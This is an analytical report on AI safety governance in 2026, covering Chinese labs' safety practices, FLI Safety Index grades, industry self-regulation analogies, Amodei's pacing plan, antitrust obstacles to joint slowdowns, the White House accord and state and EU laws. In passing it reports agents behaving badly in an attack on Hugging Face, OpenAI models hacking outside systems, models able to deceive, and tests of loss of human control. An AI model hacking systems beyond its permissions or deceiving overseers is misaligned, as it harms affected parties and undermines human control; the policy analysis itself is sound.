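The example of American companies can't fully explain the change, since Chinese companies had been able to read American system cards for years. The Chinese government is a more likely cause. In September it added loss of human control to its AI safety framework, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke also credits the debate abroad about existential risk, and argues that the Communist Party has little incentive to tolerate machines it can't control. All these pressures increased within a few months, so the timing can't show which mattered most.

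The companies also differ in how much they sacrificed. Moonshot gave up some of its model's capabilities, which is good evidence that it took the danger seriously. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed for safety, but a company also earns more from a model that nobody else can run. Tencent and DeepSeek brought in outsiders for a specific assessment, which is closer to OpenAI's older testing than to using embedded evaluators.

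Chinese researchers are doing some of this work independently of the companies. A safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients for humans losing control were already present and measurable. Such tests could put pressure on developers, since anyone can repeat them on an open-weight model.

### How outsiders grade the companies

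The Future of Life Institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on about three dozen indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The marks run from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A). Two editions in 2025 gave these results:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
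| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |
| Zhipu | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) |

Most of Anthropic's rivals moved closer to it, as we would expect in a race to the top. OpenAI's gap shrank from 0.54 to 0.36 points and Google's from 0.88 to 0.59. The two lowest scorers improved most. But xAI and Meta, the weakest of the American companies, hardly changed, and Anthropic barely improved. This is a weaker kind of race to the top than one in which every company, including the leader, keeps improving.

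The two editions were only five months apart, and both the panel and the indicators changed between them, so small differences mean little. A company can also improve its mark through disclosure, by answering the survey or publishing a policy, just as a country can climb an index of AI readiness by publishing a strategy. Both editions predate Anthropic dropping its promise to pause and the incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show how these affected developers' standards.

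### Labour, pollution and airlines

Researchers have studied for decades whether competition raises or lowers standards in other industries. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) examined 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and found that those exporting to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The link was weaker for how employers actually treated workers.

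By contrast, *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) found that countries tended to lower their labour standards when other countries did. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the text of the law. The two studies are compatible, because governments can pass better laws to please foreign customers while enforcing them less strictly to attract factories.

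AI developers could similarly publish impressive frameworks and spend little on carrying them out. But AI customers would find it harder than clothing companies do to insist on better practice. A clothing company can move its orders to another country fairly easily, while a business that wants a frontier model has only a few possible suppliers.

The chemical industry offers a closer parallel to the White House accord. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical companies' trade association later created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles for its members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and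 no serious penalties, so a heavily polluting company could join and share the good reputation of cleaner members.

Voluntary standards have worked better when someone checks compliance. To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, companies must pass an outside audit. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certified American plants complied better with air pollution law than similar plants without certification. This supports using outside evaluators in AI. But ISO auditors have a written standard to check against, and pollution inspectors can measure a plant's emissions, whereas nobody can yet measure a model's hidden aims as directly.

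Flying continued to get safer after the United States began letting airlines compete freely on fares and routes in 1978, and people who think competition and safety can go together often cite this example. However, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, particularly among the smaller airlines. If AI developers behave the same way, the greatest danger may come from companies struggling to keep up, and a good example from Anthropic would do little to relieve the financial pressure on them.

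Airlines also have strong reasons for caution that AI developers lack. Passengers notice when a plane crashes, and investigators publish the cause so that every airline can learn from it. When the government freed airlines to compete on price, it kept its safety rules and its inspectors, who can ground an unsafe plane. METR has no similar power to stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training a model.

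## Whether common rules would do better

Supporters of common rules want AI to have something like the inspectors who can ground any airline's unsafe plane. In Gan's model, a rule that binds every lab reduces the danger far more than one lab's restraint does.

In 2026, companies, the White House, Congress and several American states all tried to create common rules for AI developers. Most of the resulting measures make developers disclose more or check more, and hardly any of them limit how fast developers can build AI.

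### Why Amodei called for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for no longer relying on developers to compete on safety. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He concluded that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities as well as spend money on safety.

Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter, made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them for these faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have such faults, and researchers can learn from them. Extra time now would let companies make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

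The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. In the first, each company admits embedded evaluators, which it can do alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

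Amodei still describes the plan as a way to encourage a race to the top, but only the first of its three steps works that way. The other two depend on rules that bind competitors.

In his follow-up essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law. The most unusual would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It is also delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks.

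The difference between the 14 days Anthropic will wait voluntarily and the 60 to 90 it wants required by law is a rough measure of what a common rule could add. Anthropic, the company that argues hardest for waiting, will wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. But it gives up nothing by asking for a long wait in a law that may never pass, so the 60 to 90 days are weaker evidence of its intentions than the 14. Investors didn't seem worried by the voluntary measures, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

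### What rival leaders promised

Support for slowing down had been growing since July. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", including Leo Gao, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

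The leaders of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied after an hour, and Altman replied an hour and a half after that. That evening Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct", though the details still needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

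Their praise came with few promises. Altman agreed to admit embedded evaluators and said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Berkowitz reports no specific promise from Musk or Hassabis, and none of the four leaders named a maximum speed for their company.

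The companies also had political reasons to sound cautious. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

An AI company can slow down on its own whenever it likes, but if it agrees with its competitors to slow down together, it may break American antitrust law, which protects competition (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

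Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reason for them, including agreements to limit output, such as oil companies agreeing to pump less oil. A joint pause by AI companies would also be an agreement among competitors to supply less, at least for a time.

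The risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. The developers resume work after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Each company could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving would make a pause reliable, but they would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

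Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

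On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit against the companies whose leaders had backed pacing. The suit accused them of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is the new name of Musk's xAI.) Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader may have decided independently. A signed pacing agreement would be much stronger evidence in a future lawsuit.

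A law requiring developers to stop at a given level of danger would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What the proposed exemption would allow

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill (S. 5105) that would allow, but not require, companies to make such agreements. Members of the House introduced a matching bill (H.R. 9914) the same day.

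The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions. One would let companies share information and help one another deal with serious AI security risks. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

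The bill covers theft or copying of AI by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that makes these dangers likely. It could therefore cover the kind of slowdown Amodei wants, although its sponsors say little about slowing down. A statement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mainly presents the bill as protection against Chinese companies that copy American models. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill.

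Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the agreement serving any other aim. That could be hard to prove for a company that was also short of chips or glad to postpone an expensive training run.

The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase total risk. Because the bill counts dangerous AI development by a hostile country as one of the risks, an administration that opposed a slowdown could argue that pausing would help China. The bill keeps the companies' notices secret, so the public couldn't easily judge who was right.

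The information-sharing exemption expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The text doesn't repeat that exclusion for agreements to delay AI, so only the "exclusive purpose" test would stop companies from adding such terms to those agreements. Lawmakers could easily close this gap if they want to prevent a cartel.

Even a perfect exemption would not change any company's incentives, because the bill does not require companies to join an agreement or penalize them for leaving one.

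Many antitrust lawyers would prefer a smaller change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathered the views of experts from across the political spectrum, most of whom opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the government. For example, a group of companies could ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would object to their plan. That would be quicker than an act of Congress and easier to correct. But it would protect companies less from private lawsuits or from the states, which federal promises don't bind.

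The Trump administration has been hostile to a broad antitrust exemption for AI companies. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked both Congress and regulators for one so that they could slow down together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

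### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, didn't sign.

The accord sets out four layers of controls, which Mascellino describes:

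1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
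4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could help when executives don't want to hear bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard directly from safety staff might have intervened. But its members would still owe their positions to the company, and the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule them.

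The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the race unchanged. It doesn't set a common level of acceptable danger either, and states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Two companies could have all four layers and still make very different decisions about the same dangerous model.

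Deutscher notes that the companies already followed several of the recommended practices. The accord may matter more for what it leads to, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and, according to the text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

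### What state and European laws require

Several governments have gone further and passed binding laws. The Paypers (2026) compares the state rules for large frontier developers in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | What every covered developer must do | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
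| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | How much danger it accepts, and when to change its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | What its framework promises |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year | What its framework promises |
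| The EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | Which methods it uses and, under the EU's code of practice, how much risk it accepts |

The state laws require every large developer to tell the public what it plans to do. This makes it harder for a company to gain an advantage through secrecy and easier for customers and journalists to compare companies. California can also enforce a company's own framework, so a developer that promises a test and skips it can face a fine.

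But a developer can avoid that fine by promising less. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum that every framework has to meet, and it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The fines are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company might comply anyway to protect its reputation, but the fine alone wouldn't be enough to make it delay a valuable model.

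The EU AI Act is stricter because it requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks as well as describe what they are doing about them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $81 billion, so 3% would be about $2.4 billion. The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

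A company can comply with all four of these laws while developing new models as fast as its chips allow, because none of them limits the pace of development. The laws may still slow a developer down if an audit or test finds a problem, and the EU could make a careless release very expensive.

Congress could set one rule for the whole country, and it could also remove existing rules. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this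 Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Parekh (2026) says in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may improve the chances of such a law. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

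### Rules that suit the companies

When Amodei called for common rules, critics accused him of trying to protect Anthropic. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

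Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to make its rivals do the testing and auditing it already does. It was also ahead in the race, and it wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that affected everyone equally would help keep the leading companies in front.

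Expensive rules can also keep small companies out. If an annual audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would be 1% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, but less than 0.01% for one with $81 billion. This is why California and New York apply their main requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A waiting period for frontier models would likewise fall mainly on the leaders, and might even help smaller companies by giving them more time to catch up.

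Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge by adopting a shorter wait and delaying its next model without a law requiring it. But whether the rule is good doesn't depend on Anthropic's conduct. Seat belt laws would still save lives if a seat belt maker had lobbied for them. The better reason for suspicion is that a company may leave the rules that would cost it most out of its proposals. Karpf therefore wants the government to decide the rules, and argues that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

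Common rules could lead to a cartel. If the leading companies agreed to release new models less often, they could spend less on research and charge the same prices for older models. One of the Chamber's experts points to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Outsiders could find it hard to tell a cartel from an honest safety agreement, since both would mean fewer new models.

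Some details would help to distinguish an honest agreement from collusion. An honest agreement would specify the danger and what would end the delay, and it would leave each company free to cut prices and serve more customers with its existing models. Outside evaluators could check that the companies were using the time for safety work. A law has a further advantage over a private agreement, because legislators can debate it in public and the companies can't quietly change its terms.

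### Rivals abroad

American law can't make Chinese companies slow down in China. Sacks and other critics of pacing argue that adversaries would catch up, and Amodei agrees that this limits what democracies can do alone.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new generation of models could set American developers back by up to six to nine months over three generations. That is about as long as the seven-month American lead that Epoch AI measured. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the companies could continue their research with older models during the wait. Chinese developers also learn partly by copying American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy.

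The EU AI Act covers Chinese models sold in Europe, but it can't control what a Chinese company does with an unreleased model in China. AI would speed up AI research through this kind of internal use.

A speed limit that bound everyone would therefore need an international agreement. ABC News describes three levels of agreement proposed by Amodei. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

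The comparison is encouraging because the Cold War rivals signed those treaties without trusting each other, but they could use satellites to count each other's missile silos. Satellites can't check AI development in the same way, because a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the companies' records. The United States and China would both have to allow this in an industry that each considers vital to its security. Trump and Xi have said too little about the guardrails they discussed in November to show whether they would consider it.
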